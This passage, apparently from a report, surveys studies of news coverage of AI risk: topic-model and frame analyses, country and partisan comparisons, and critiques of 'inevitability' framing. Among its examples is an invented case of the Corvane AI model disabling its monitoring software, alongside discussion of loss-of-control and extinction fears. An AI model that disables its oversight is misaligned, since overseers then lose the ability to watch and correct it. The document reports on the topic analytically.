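If an article is 80% topic A, where "human" makes up 1% of words, and 20% topic B, where it makes up 0.1%, the chance that any given word in the article is "human" is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.82%. The software starts with only the word counts and searches for the topic shares and word probabilities that best reproduce them. The researcher chooses the number of topics and names them. Shen tried 16 options for the number of topics and settled on 18 topics, but one still mixes data centres with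 medicines.

"Researcher" and "human" are both among the ten most likely words in a topic whose top word is "Google", so the Corvane sentence would push its article towards that topic. The model would not capture the sentence's claim, because it would count a sentence saying that the human race could wipe out AI the same way.

Frame semantics preserves the grammar of a sentence. A semantic frame, unlike the news frames described earlier, is a type of situation with roles to fill. "Warned" evokes the Warning frame, whose roles include a speaker (the former researcher) and a message (that AI could wipe out the human race). Software trained on FrameNet, a database of these frames, can tag them in thousands of sentences. But "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" also evokes the Warning frame, so a count of Warning frames combines warnings about extinction with warnings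 about AI-generated images.

None of the three methods would detect whether the article explains why an AI system might do such a thing, so they can't replace the argument checklist.

### The New York Times from 1986, and the technology press from 2010

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record, covering more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. Software found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers then rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any specific hopes and fears it contained.

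Coverage of AI shrank after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and grew steeply from late 2009. Throughout, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worry about jobs also grew. The complaint that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988.

The finding about control rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked that rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong, but requiring two workers to mark it would have missed 41% of the real cases. They found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015. The renewed interest followed a front-page story about a 2009 meeting on AI's long-term future, held by a panel that Horvitz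 had co-chaired. So AI researchers were bringing the fear of lost control into the news well before the 2023 letters.

*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) analyzes 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. Wired and Gizmodo, which are technology titles, supplied 45% of the sample and the Times 15%, so the results only partly describe general newspapers.

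The researchers' program gave each word in an article a weight, which was higher if the article used the word often and lower if many other articles used it too. It then sorted each article into one of 14 clusters based on similar vocabulary. The number of articles in the governance cluster, which covered regulation, privacy and law, rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Coverage as a whole peaked in 2018.

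Nguyen and Hekman also built a dictionary of four risks. Biased data or discrimination came up in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cyber-crime and cyber-war in 621, and disinformation in 279. Over half of all the articles mentioned at least one of these, and such mentions became more common over the decade. The dictionary has no category for extinction or loss of control, so "more critical" coverage largely means more coverage of the harms that present-harms critics care about. An article on a book predicting a machine takeover might well have been grouped into the largest cluster, "Robots in Culture", whose typical words include "fiction" and "novel".

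The average tone also became more negative. The Times had the lowest average score, at −0.15, followed by the Guardian at −0.02, Wired at 0.08 and Gizmodo at 0.32. Scores within each publication typically varied by about 1 point either way, so many Times articles were more positive than the average Gizmodo article.

The tone of AI coverage is hard to judge without a baseline, because so much news is negative. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) provide one for January 2022 to September 2024, using language models to classify articles. AI was covered less negatively than other subjects, even after ChatGPT's release. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles from the same outlets that the search had caught but that weren't mainly about AI.

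### Before and after ChatGPT

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund gathered articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The sample does not include the New York Times, the main source in much of the other research. The 5,846 articles contained 49,120 sentences about AI, in which software tagged about 420,000 semantic frames.

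The number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month. This is a little over sixfold, not the tenfold increase reported in the abstract. Some of the growth may be artificial, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages.

To measure danger, Ryazanov and colleagues started with every frame that occurred at least 100 times. They read the definitions and some random examples, and kept 19 frames concerned with danger or with related subjects such as crime, weapons and deception. Together these rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames. Only four of the 19 changed by clearly more than chance:

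- Warning tripled its share.
- Risky situation, in which something is dangerous, rose by 87%.
- Being at risk, in which somebody or something is in danger, rose by 39%.
- Predicament, which mostly picks up the word "problem", fell by 39%.

The frames closest in meaning to extinction, Catastrophe, Killing and Destroying, did not change significantly. News sites reported many more people warning about AI, but catastrophe took up about the same share of their coverage.

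Use of the Leadership frame, which covers chief executives, ministers and other people in charge, rose by about 70%, and frames for statements also became more common. This fits the earlier complaint that powerful people do much of the talking, though the software did not record what they said.

Two coders then read 400 sentences containing danger frames, 200 from each period. By one coder's count, AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other coder's figures were 31% and 67.5%. They also recorded what kind of danger each sentence described:

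| Danger from AI | First coder, before → after | Second coder, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or broad | 26 → 56 | 32 → 61 |
| Existential, including extinction | 23 → 33 | 21 → 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 → 17 | 4 → 16 |
| Jobs | 6 → 11 | 5 → 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 → 11 | 0 → 7 |
| All | 70 → 128 | 62 → 135 |

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to fraud and other misuse, but in their own data, sentences about unspecified dangers increased more. Those rose by about 30 in both counts, while sentences about crime and cheating rose by 8 in one count and 12 in the other.

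The change in existential danger is harder to judge. The first coder's increase of ten sentences could easily be chance, and the second coder's increase of 14 is borderline. As a share of the sentences in which AI was the threat, existential danger fell from about a third to about a quarter. But the total number of danger frames grew more than ninefold, so the number of sentences about existential danger must have grown too. People who felt in early 2023 that extinction was suddenly getting much more coverage were right, although coverage of other worries about AI was growing faster.

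These counts have weaknesses. The coders' reported agreement, about 80%, applies only to whether AI was a danger, a remedy or neither. It doesn't cover the finer categories, where one coder classed 16 of the earlier sentences as fiction or chatbot output and the other classed none that way. The mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before ChatGPT's release, and the Indian sites had published little about AI until then, so some of the change in tone may come from outlets that had just started covering AI.

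### Danger with no object

For someone trying to follow the dispute over extinction, the most important finding is that coverage increasingly mentions danger without specifying it. Suppose a newspaper reports that ministers will meet next month to discuss "the risks of AI". A reader who has just heard Hinton interviewed will probably think of machines that escape control, while one whose job application was rejected by a screening program will think of that. Each could conclude that the government shares their concern, though the article gives neither of them grounds to think so.

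The proposed remedies differ just as much, from halting the most advanced work to setting disclosure rules for companies. A minister who promises to "take AI risks seriously" hasn't committed to any of them, and a journalist who repeats the phrase without asking which risks the minister means hides that lack of commitment. The vagueness also helps accelerationists, because they can respond to the least plausible version of the worry.

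The semantic frames show signs of the same vagueness. The frame Risky situation, which a sentence can evoke without naming anyone in danger, grew more than twice as fast as Being at risk, which requires somebody or something to be at risk. But vagueness grew mainly because reporters wrote far more about the dangers of AI, and they may have been no less precise than before. Among sentences in which AI was the threat, the unspecified share rose from 37% to 44% by one count and fell from 52% to 45% by the other.

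### What headlines can show

For *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (2023), Roe and Perkins collected 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and sorted them by hand. The monthly number of headlines rose fivefold in that period. They placed 248 headlines (37%) under "impending danger" and 173 (26%) under explanation. Only a minority presented AI as useful.

The danger theme is very broad. Its examples include one about robots taking people's jobs and another reporting Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". The 37% would not change if an equal number of stories about unemployment replaced those that mention extinction.

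Headline studies are a good way to measure what people see when they scroll past stories without opening them, which is how people get much of their news. They are a poor guide to the articles themselves. Editors write headlines to attract attention, and a quoted warning fits in a headline more easily than the reasons for it. Articles can also discuss risks that their headlines don't mention. Shen read full articles from the Wall Street Journal and found that one called "The Best Ways to Ask ChatGPT Questions" discussed bias and false answers, while a report on a Hollywood strike had a full paragraph on AI replacing writers. Roe and Perkins's method would classify the first as an explanation and leave out the second, because its headline doesn't mention AI.

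This collection and the one by Ryazanov and colleagues both stop at the end of May 2023, so they include the response to the pause letter but almost none of the coverage of the one-sentence extinction statement.

### Counts that reach 2024 and 2025

Shen counted Wall Street Journal articles through December 2025 that combine an AI term with a risk word. Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most sharply after 2022. Because "risk" and "uncertainty" are everyday words in a financial newspaper, much of that increase probably reflects more articles about AI, whether or not they treat it as dangerous.

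To test whether news about AI risk affects share prices, Shen divided the coverage by type of harm. The program compared each topic's 50 most probable words with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that groups risks into seven domains. The domain for AI safety and system failures, where loss of control would most naturally belong, had a weight of zero in every topic because no topic's vocabulary was close enough to the definition. The Journal did not ignore the subject, since the collection includes the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction".

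The domain names can mislead too. Shen's "misinformation" series comes from part of a single topic, about elections, politics and regulation. It rises with news of the European Union's AI Act and of the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at a 2023 summit on AI safety, so it may include some news about catastrophic risk. The clearest new development in 2024 and 2025 was in the series for social, economic and environmental harm, whose largest peaks came from stories about data centres' electricity and water use.

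Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, applied a newer kind of topic model to 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to June 2024. The model represents words as points in space, with words that appear in similar contexts close together, so it keeps some of the meaning that a bag of words loses. The newspaper topics they list include "X-risk Campaigns" and "Acceleration", but neither clearly matches the debate over AI risk and accelerationism. The words closest to "X-risk Campaigns" include "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", which suggests the movement against killer robots at least as much as the one against superintelligence. The words closest to "Acceleration" include "postpandemic". They also list a topic called "Existential Risk", with "wipe out" and "take over" among its words, but it comes from Twitter posts.

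| Study | Period | Corpus | Main finding | Is extinction risk separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 1986–2016 | New York Times | Mostly optimistic; fear of lost control tripled | Nearly: loss of control, and a "singularity" that harms humanity |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010–May 2021 | 3,098 articles, two newspapers and two technology titles | More on governance, bias and surveillance | No |
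| Ryazanov and colleagues | June 2022–May 2023 | 5,846 articles, 18 free sites | Warnings tripled their share | Only in 400 hand-coded sentences |
| Roe and Perkins | January–May 2023 | 671 British headlines | 37% "impending danger" | No |
| Piper and Pearman | January 2022–September 2024 | 12,924 articles, four regions | North American AI news less negative than other news | No |
| Anthis and colleagues | 2018–June 2024 | 371,312 newspaper articles, plus Twitter posts | Newspapers wrote relatively more about devices, Twitter users about social issues | In Twitter posts |
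| Shen | 2016–2025 | Wall Street Journal | AI-and-risk articles rose from 0.31% to 7.70% | No |

None of these studies covers 2026, and none tracks extinction risk as a separate category in newspapers after May 2023. None counts accelerationism either, although Gilardi and co-authors, cited by Anthis and colleagues, proposed existential risk and effective accelerationism as two of four narratives about AI. Effective accelerationism would be hard to count with any word list, because an article can argue that delay leads to deaths, or that regulation protects large firms, without using the word "accelerate", and business pages may often use the word about sales.

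## Comparisons between countries and between left- and right-leaning outlets

Two studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos look well beyond the American and British press. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares English-language news in 27 countries and treats existential risk as a separate category. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares six countries and also compares left- and right-leaning outlets within the United States. Both studies cover January 2022 to October 2024 and use the same archive and language model, so agreement between them is only weak confirmation of their findings.

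### How a language model sorts the news

For the six-country study, the researchers searched GDELT, a database that logs online news worldwide, for 40 terms ranging from "ChatGPT" to "driverless car" and "virtual reality". This gave them 921,057 links. They kept the 178,172 that led to established news sites, and their software managed to download 31,252 articles from 115 sites. OpenAI's GPT-4o then did three jobs:

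1. It judged whether each article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad. It found one in 20,935 articles.
2. It summarised every negative effect in those articles, in one sentence each. This produced 36,793 sentences from 12,385 articles.
3. It put each sentence into one risk category.

An article counts towards a category if at least one of the sentences GPT-4o produces from it falls into that category, so one article can count towards several. For example, GPT-4o might turn a story about the Corvane model that disabled its monitoring software into one sentence about the malfunction and another about a former employee's fear of extinction.

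A language model is less likely than Zai and colleagues' software to mistake praise for criticism, but its one-sentence summaries can omit who made a claim and what attitude the article takes toward it. GPT-4o could record "AI may wipe out humanity" for a columnist who ridicules the idea as well as for one who believes it, because both have to state it. These studies therefore measure how often articles mention a risk, whether or not the writer takes it seriously.

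### Existential risk in 27 countries

The larger study covers 42,853 articles from 168 sites. American sites supplied 43% of the articles, and Indian and British sites each supplied between 11% and 12%. It includes no Latin American sites. GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles.

Two of the researchers made the categories by sorting 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They started from an existing list of risks based on government and company policies. The list did not include existential risk, so they added it, defined as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97. They arrived at 12 broad categories and kept the six in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases they had found.

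| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, elections, deception) | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias) | 32.9% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Content safety (abuse, hate speech) | 8.3% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Existential | 7.2% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

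Existential risk ranks fifth of six categories, but that ranking depends on which categories the researchers dropped. Among all 12 categories, existential risk ranked ninth by number of sentences, with 3.5% of the total. System and operational risk, which the researchers dropped, ranked third.

The last two columns of the table measure GPT-4o's errors. The researchers assigned 38 of the 1,060 summaries to existential risk. GPT-4o assigned about 48, including 36 of the researchers' 38. Its precision (the share of its labels that were right) was 36/48, or 0.75, and its recall (the share of true cases it found) was 36/38, or 0.95. If it made the same errors throughout, the true share of articles would be nearer 6% than 7%.

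GPT-4o was much worse at recognising harmless cases. The researchers judged that 97 of the summaries described no negative effect, and GPT-4o recognised about five of them. It assigned the rest to risk categories, so most categories probably include some harmless cases. The printed instructions to GPT-4o also define "existential threats", apparently by mistake, as unequal access to AI. Its high recall suggests either that it relied on the category's name or that the mistake is only in the printed version.

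The 7.2% is a share of the articles that mention some harm, and equals about 2.8% of everything the researchers downloaded. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press cares more about harms people can already see than about superintelligence, which counts against Andreessen's complaint about the amount of coverage. But they didn't measure prominence, so a front-page interview with Hinton counts the same as one line in a gadget review.

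The result also depends heavily on what researchers count. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found a share of about a quarter in the later sentences it analyzed, but it selected sentences with language about danger, which an extinction warning nearly always contains and a report on job losses often doesn't. Its data also end in May 2023, at the height of the first wave of extinction stories.

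Differences between regions were small. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America. Africa had the lowest share. Allaham and colleagues write that existential risk ranked fourth in Europe, but by their percentages it came fifth there too, behind content safety at 11.5%.

### Six countries and the MIT risk taxonomy

For the smaller study, the researchers used the same seven domains as Shen, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks from universities, governments and companies. Most loss-of-control risks fall under the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations". It includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and AI with dangerous capabilities, but also unreliable AI, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. A warning that superintelligence will kill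 everyone therefore falls in the same category as a complaint that a chatbot gets tax rules wrong.

The taxonomy also splits the checklist's extinction-risk arguments across different domains. It puts competition between laboratories under socioeconomic and environmental harm, along with unemployment and water use, and the risk that people gradually hand their decisions to machines under human-computer interaction. The study gives totals only for whole domains, so readers can't work out how much of the coverage concerned loss of control.

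The table shows the percentage of each country's articles in each domain, among articles that mention some harm. The last column gives the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the six countries' shares are from equal. If the shares were really equal, a value above 11.1 would occur less than one time in 20.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
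| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 | 54.8 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 46.9 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 | 26.0 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 28.9 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 | 12.7 |
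| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 | not significant |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 | |

Misuse was the most common concern in four of the countries, while socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common in the United States and South Africa. Figures for the domain that contains loss of control vary between countries mainly because they are low for India and Australia.

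The statistics make the differences between countries look more certain than they are. A chi-square test assumes that articles are independent of one another, but articles in the same newspaper share editors and editorial interests. The Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African articles, the Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli ones, and two outlets supplied three-quarters of the Indian ones. South Africa's 44.7% therefore mostly reflects the Daily Maverick's coverage. Allaham and colleagues suggest that discrimination gets more attention in South Africa and Israel because of the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East, though they add that they lack the local expertise to interpret such differences. The interests of the dominant newspaper in each country would explain the extra attention equally well.

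*Setting the AI Agenda* cites a study in which American articles on generative AI were more positive than those from other English-speaking countries, mostly because of specialised and local outlets. It also cites Canadian researchers who argue that mainstream media in Canada avoid controversies about AI because the country treats its AI industry as a national cause. If they are right, a country's economic stake in AI could influence its coverage as much as its political culture does.

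### Left and right in the United States

The researchers divided the sites they counted as American into five groups from left to right, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse by malicious actors was the most common concern in right-leaning outlets, appearing in 43.1% of their articles. In left-leaning outlets, the most common was socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 36.7%.

The second finding is close to a tie, because misuse appeared in 36.2% of the left-leaning articles, a difference of about five articles out of roughly 980. The contrast is clearer for socioeconomic or environmental harm, which only 25.7% of right-leaning articles mentioned. Even for these harms, the share doesn't fall steadily from left to right, since the right-centre group had the highest, at 40.2%. About four-fifths of that group's articles came from two business magazines, Forbes and Fortune.

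"Malicious actors" is also a broader category than the hackers and terrorists its name may bring to mind. The MIT definition includes automated censorship and propaganda, which were prominent in the examples from right-leaning outlets. These included fears that the government would "make AI woke" or use AI to "push a leftist agenda", and complaints that AI models favour the Washington Post and public broadcasters. Left-leaning outlets worried instead that AI could "push far-right agenda on social media" or help conspiracy theorists make baseless claims of voter fraud.

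The gap between left- and right-leaning outlets was wider for discrimination and toxicity than for any other domain, with the topic appearing in 36.1% of right-leaning articles and 24.9% of left-leaning ones. The two groups also often wrote about different victims. Right-leaning outlets covered Google's Gemini, which had drawn America's founders as people of colour, and moderation systems that flagged negative comments about women more readily than those about men. Left-leaning outlets covered algorithms that turned down mortgage applicants of colour and the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her because a face-recognition system had wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect.

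The quoted phrases may be GPT-4o's wording, since the researchers had it summarise harms rather than copy out sentences, but some are close to what people were saying. One right-leaning example describes AI as a means "to clean the internet of conservative thought". In Fox Business' *Expert sounds the alarm over an 'ever greater threat' to conservative thought*, Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press for liberal bias, accuses technology companies of "trying to clean the Internet of our views". The centre also runs NewsBusters, which supplied a quarter of the right-leaning articles, so part of the apparent partisan pattern may be one organisation's campaign.

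Schneider later dismissed the mass layoffs predicted by "left-wing doomsayers" while warning that AI was censoring conservatives, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), the centre's own free-speech project. "Doomsayers" here means people who expect unemployment, not extinction.

The two studies can seem to contradict each other. Right-leaning outlets in North America led on "societal risks" in the 27-country study, with 58.8%, but right-leaning American outlets came last among American outlets on "socioeconomic and environmental" harm in the six-country study. This is probably because "societal risks" include election manipulation and harm to the news media, which fall under other categories in the MIT taxonomy. A claim such as "conservative media ignore AI's effects on society" would therefore fit the six-country study but contradict the 27-country study.

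### What the sample leaves out

The researchers downloaded only 17.5% of the links that passed their filter. The rest were dead or behind a paywall or sign-up page. Since the lost articles outnumber the downloaded ones by almost five to one, even a moderate difference between the two groups would affect the results. If 20% of the downloaded articles and 30% of the lost ones concerned system safety, for example, the true share would be about 28%. Nobody knows whether the lost articles differ, or in which direction.

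The sample of articles with negative effects still includes leading newspapers, with 503 articles from the Washington Post, 366 from the New York Times and 803 from the Guardian (38% of the British total). But neither the Wall Street Journal nor Fox News is among the five largest suppliers of articles in any political group. Losing paywalled articles may not be a serious fault in a study of what most people read, because the broader public tends to get its news from open sites, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. It matters more in a study of what politicians and investors read in the most influential newspapers.

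Uneven losses could also change the partisan comparison. Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post supplied over 90% of the right-leaning articles, and most of them specialise in political commentary. The largest left-leaning source was Mashable, which covers technology and entertainment. Commentary sites would probably write more about censorship and less about workplaces than Mashable does, whatever their politics.

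The political ratings are also a problem because they apply to whole sites. Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines* describes research which found that individual journalists have a significant influence on political slant, though less than outlets do. Giving every article its outlet's rating therefore hides differences within each outlet, which would usually make the gap between left and right look smaller than it is. The researchers also mistakenly counted Channel NewsAsia, from Singapore, and The Economist, from London, as American, and together these supplied about a third of the "least biased" group.

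Random classification errors would also shrink the gap. But systematic errors could create a false gap if GPT-4o classified the two sides' complaints differently, for instance by filing "AI silences conservatives" under misuse and "AI silences minorities" under discrimination. The researchers tested its sorting on 300 summaries and got an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.90, with 1.00 for system safety. They don't report separate scores for left- and right-leaning outlets. The instructions they print for this step are from the 27-country study, which used different categories, so another team couldn't repeat the step exactly.

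### Does an outlet's leaning predict attention to extinction?

Left- and right-leaning outlets probably differ only a little, if at all, in how often they mention existential risk. The most direct evidence comes from the 27-country study, where it appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning articles and 6.8% of left-leaning ones. The researchers report no significance test for this gap. If each group had about a thousand articles, the gap would be borderline statistically significant.

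Geography could explain some of the difference between left- and right-leaning outlets. In Europe, right-leaning outlets supplied 12.1% of the articles and left-leaning ones only 2.5%, while in North America left-leaning outlets supplied more than right-leaning ones. The global figure for right-leaning outlets therefore gives more weight to Europe, where outlets generally mentioned existential risk more than in North America.

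The most striking partisan figure comes from Oceania, where 23.1% of right-leaning articles mentioned existential risk. That figure and the 61.5% reported for societal risks in the same group are consistent with three and eight articles out of 13. In Asia, where right-leaning outlets also led on existential risk, the right-leaning group had 25 articles.

The American evidence suggests a similar pattern, but it consists only of examples. Within the system-safety domain, Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets concentrated on poor performance, such as a chatbot whose guardrails users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on catastrophe, including a "loss of control over human civilization". They don't count how often each occurred. Straight Arrow News' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* provides another example, the coverage of Hinton's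 comparison of AI with climate change. Of the 11 outlets it tracked that carried the story, seven were centrist and none leaned left.

Studies of tone often find left-leaning outlets more negative about AI, but in the two studies described here this mainly reflects the concerns of present-harms critics rather than warnings of extinction. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023) analysed 7,840 articles and found liberal-leaning American media more averse to AI, which it attributes to concern that AI magnifies social bias. Dolan (2025), in *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*, reports Mikyung Chang's comparison of two South Korean newspapers in the seven months after ChatGPT's release. The conservative Chosun Ilbo mostly presented AI as "development", while the progressive Hankyoreh was more likely to present it as "crisis",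 over issues such as privacy, fake news and unemployment.

The partisan difference in tone isn't universal either. In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, having registered the predictions in advance. Paluch expected the tone to become more positive, but it became slightly more negative, at a similar rate in left, centre and right outlets. Around ChatGPT's release, the tone shifted in a more positive direction in left and centre outlets than in right-leaning ones. Language about the future became more optimistic, especially in centre outlets. In Britain, the 2018 study found that left- and right-leaning outlets emphasised different things, but Roe and Perkins saw no strong polarisation in 2023 headlines. CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) argues that Fox News and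 the New York Times describe AI in the same "paranoid" style.

An outlet's political leaning may affect what it uses AI's dangers to justify more than how much it writes about them. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, found that Fox News presents AI risk mainly as a Chinese threat, as ideological overreach by "the Left" and as something for individuals to deal with. On the argument checklist, the Chinese threat is a reason to build AI faster, so an outlet can write often about AI's dangers and still support acceleration.

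Right-leaning outlets disagree about extinction risk. In September 2026, when a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI might be the most dangerous technology humanity has ever created, Fox News interviewed him at length about the global threat. The conservative site The Daily Wire attacked the coverage in *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, pointing out how briefly he had worked at the company.

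## Close readings of how articles present AI's future

Researchers mostly use discourse analysis to study whether an article treats AI's arrival as something people could still prevent, because counts of sources and topics can't show this. They read a small number of articles closely for what the wording assumes, who is described as acting, and which options are never mentioned.

Here are two openings for the same story about the invented company Corvane:

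> AI is coming to the city's classrooms this September.

> The school board voted 5–4 on Tuesday to put Corvane's AI tutor in the city's classrooms this September.

Both can be true, but the first presents AI as the actor and leaves out the buyer, the seller and the option of not buying.

Real headlines often make AI the actor too. Al Jazeera Journalism Review lists the BBC's "How evil can AI be?" and Dawn News's "AI is taking over creativity", and is most concerned about such wording in reports on war, where companies make the algorithmic weapons and armies use them. Johnson and Verdicchio, whom Anthis and colleagues cite, warn that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of the people who build and use machines for the autonomy of the machines themselves. MIRI would reject that as a general rule, because its argument concerns machines that pursue goals nobody gave them. Making AI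 the actor is therefore misleading in the classroom story, but in a story about loss of control it reflects one side's position.

In the Tow Center's *Traps of Ideology and Unexamined Positions*, Sara Watson calls technological determinism a common blind spot among technology critics, because they often blame a device for its social effects and neglect how people use it.

The best-known procedure is Norman Fairclough's critical discourse analysis. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, applies it to British news about extinction risk. The analyst starts with vocabulary and grammar, then looks at who produced the article, whom it quotes and who reads it, and finally asks how the article fits the distribution of power in society. Practitioners take the side of people they consider disadvantaged and are expected to say that they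 are doing so.

### How to check a close reading

The analyst chooses both the articles and what to notice in them, so a close reading needs some outside check. The simplest is to publish the evidence, as Horváthová did by attaching annotated copies of the articles, so that readers can dispute the interpretation line by line.

Software can also help choose which articles to read closely. For *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) collected 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles on big data and AI, published between October 2019 and July 2024. A topic model found 20 topics in each language. The researchers labelled the topics independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and then read the articles most typical of each topic. This method kept them from simply picking articles that suited them, though they could still misread the ones selected.

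Some claims about wording can be checked by counting. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) uses 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, published before and after ChatGPT's release, to build an index of how far they present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. An index like this could disprove a close reader's claim that journalists increasingly write as though AI acts alone.

Paganoni and Becerra write that the 2023 pause letter "arguably reflects a push for industry self-regulation". But the letter also said that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree to pause quickly, which seems inconsistent with wanting the industry to regulate itself.

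Claims about omissions are the hardest to check, because every article omits most of what could be said about its subject. To show that newspapers ignored people who would refuse AI, a researcher would need to use other sources to list items such as protests, lawsuits and critical reports, then count how many the newspapers covered. Without such a list, a claim that something is missing may only reflect the analyst's wish for more coverage of it.

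### "Open-ended technological inevitability"

João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. According to the University of Manchester, they found less hype than critics of the press allege, much as Vicsek and colleagues did in American newspapers. Magalhães and Smit repeatedly found the idea that AI will change society whatever anyone does, though nobody knows how. They call this "open-ended technological inevitability".

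The "open-ended" part distinguishes this from plain technological determinism, in which technology pushes society in one direction. In the three newspapers, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over where AI is going, but rarely over whether it should come at all. Magalhães and Smit describe this coverage as a "mediated technological drama" in which journalists take part in the story as well as report it. News organisations are also adopting AI, and according to UMass Amherst's summary of their work, Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin think the way these organisations present it sometimes reinforces the sense of inevitability.

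All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. The university treats these comparisons as signs of existential fear, which seems right, but the climate comparison fits the idea that AI is unstoppable much better than the nuclear one does. Some further warming is already unavoidable, and the rest depends on what people do. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons haven't, partly because of treaties and controls on materials, and MIRI's plan to track specialised hardware resembles those controls.

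Writers who have the arms race in mind can also use the nuclear comparison to support the opposite policy. Paganoni and Becerra found English-language stories that called the contest between the United States and China a new "arms race" or "Cold War 2.0". Spanish-language coverage had no equivalent topic and focused more on European regulation. In the reports on military AI, they found long discussions of how much autonomy weapons should have, but little on the political and economic reasons for building them.

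Magalhães concludes from his study that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists "have ended up serving the interests of Big Tech". He accepts that the companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, but thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who have long called for "radical resistance". Fabio Giglietto summarises the problem similarly in his notes on *AI hype in journalism*, an editorial by Dodds and colleagues. The framing, he writes, excludes the question of whether such futures should arrive at all.

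### Whom inevitability helps

The charge is most convincing for companies that sell AI. A hospital manager who believes that every hospital will soon use AI will negotiate the price rather than question whether to buy it. Some company leaders also describe the technology as inevitable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb.

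It is less obvious that presenting AI as inevitable helps accelerationists. If nothing anyone does makes a difference, they have nothing to ask for. Andreessen's argument that delaying AI will lead to deaths only makes sense if delay is possible. Accelerationists benefit from the narrower claim that AI will come anyway and the only open questions are how soon and who gets it first. That claim rules out a halt but still lets them argue for speed.

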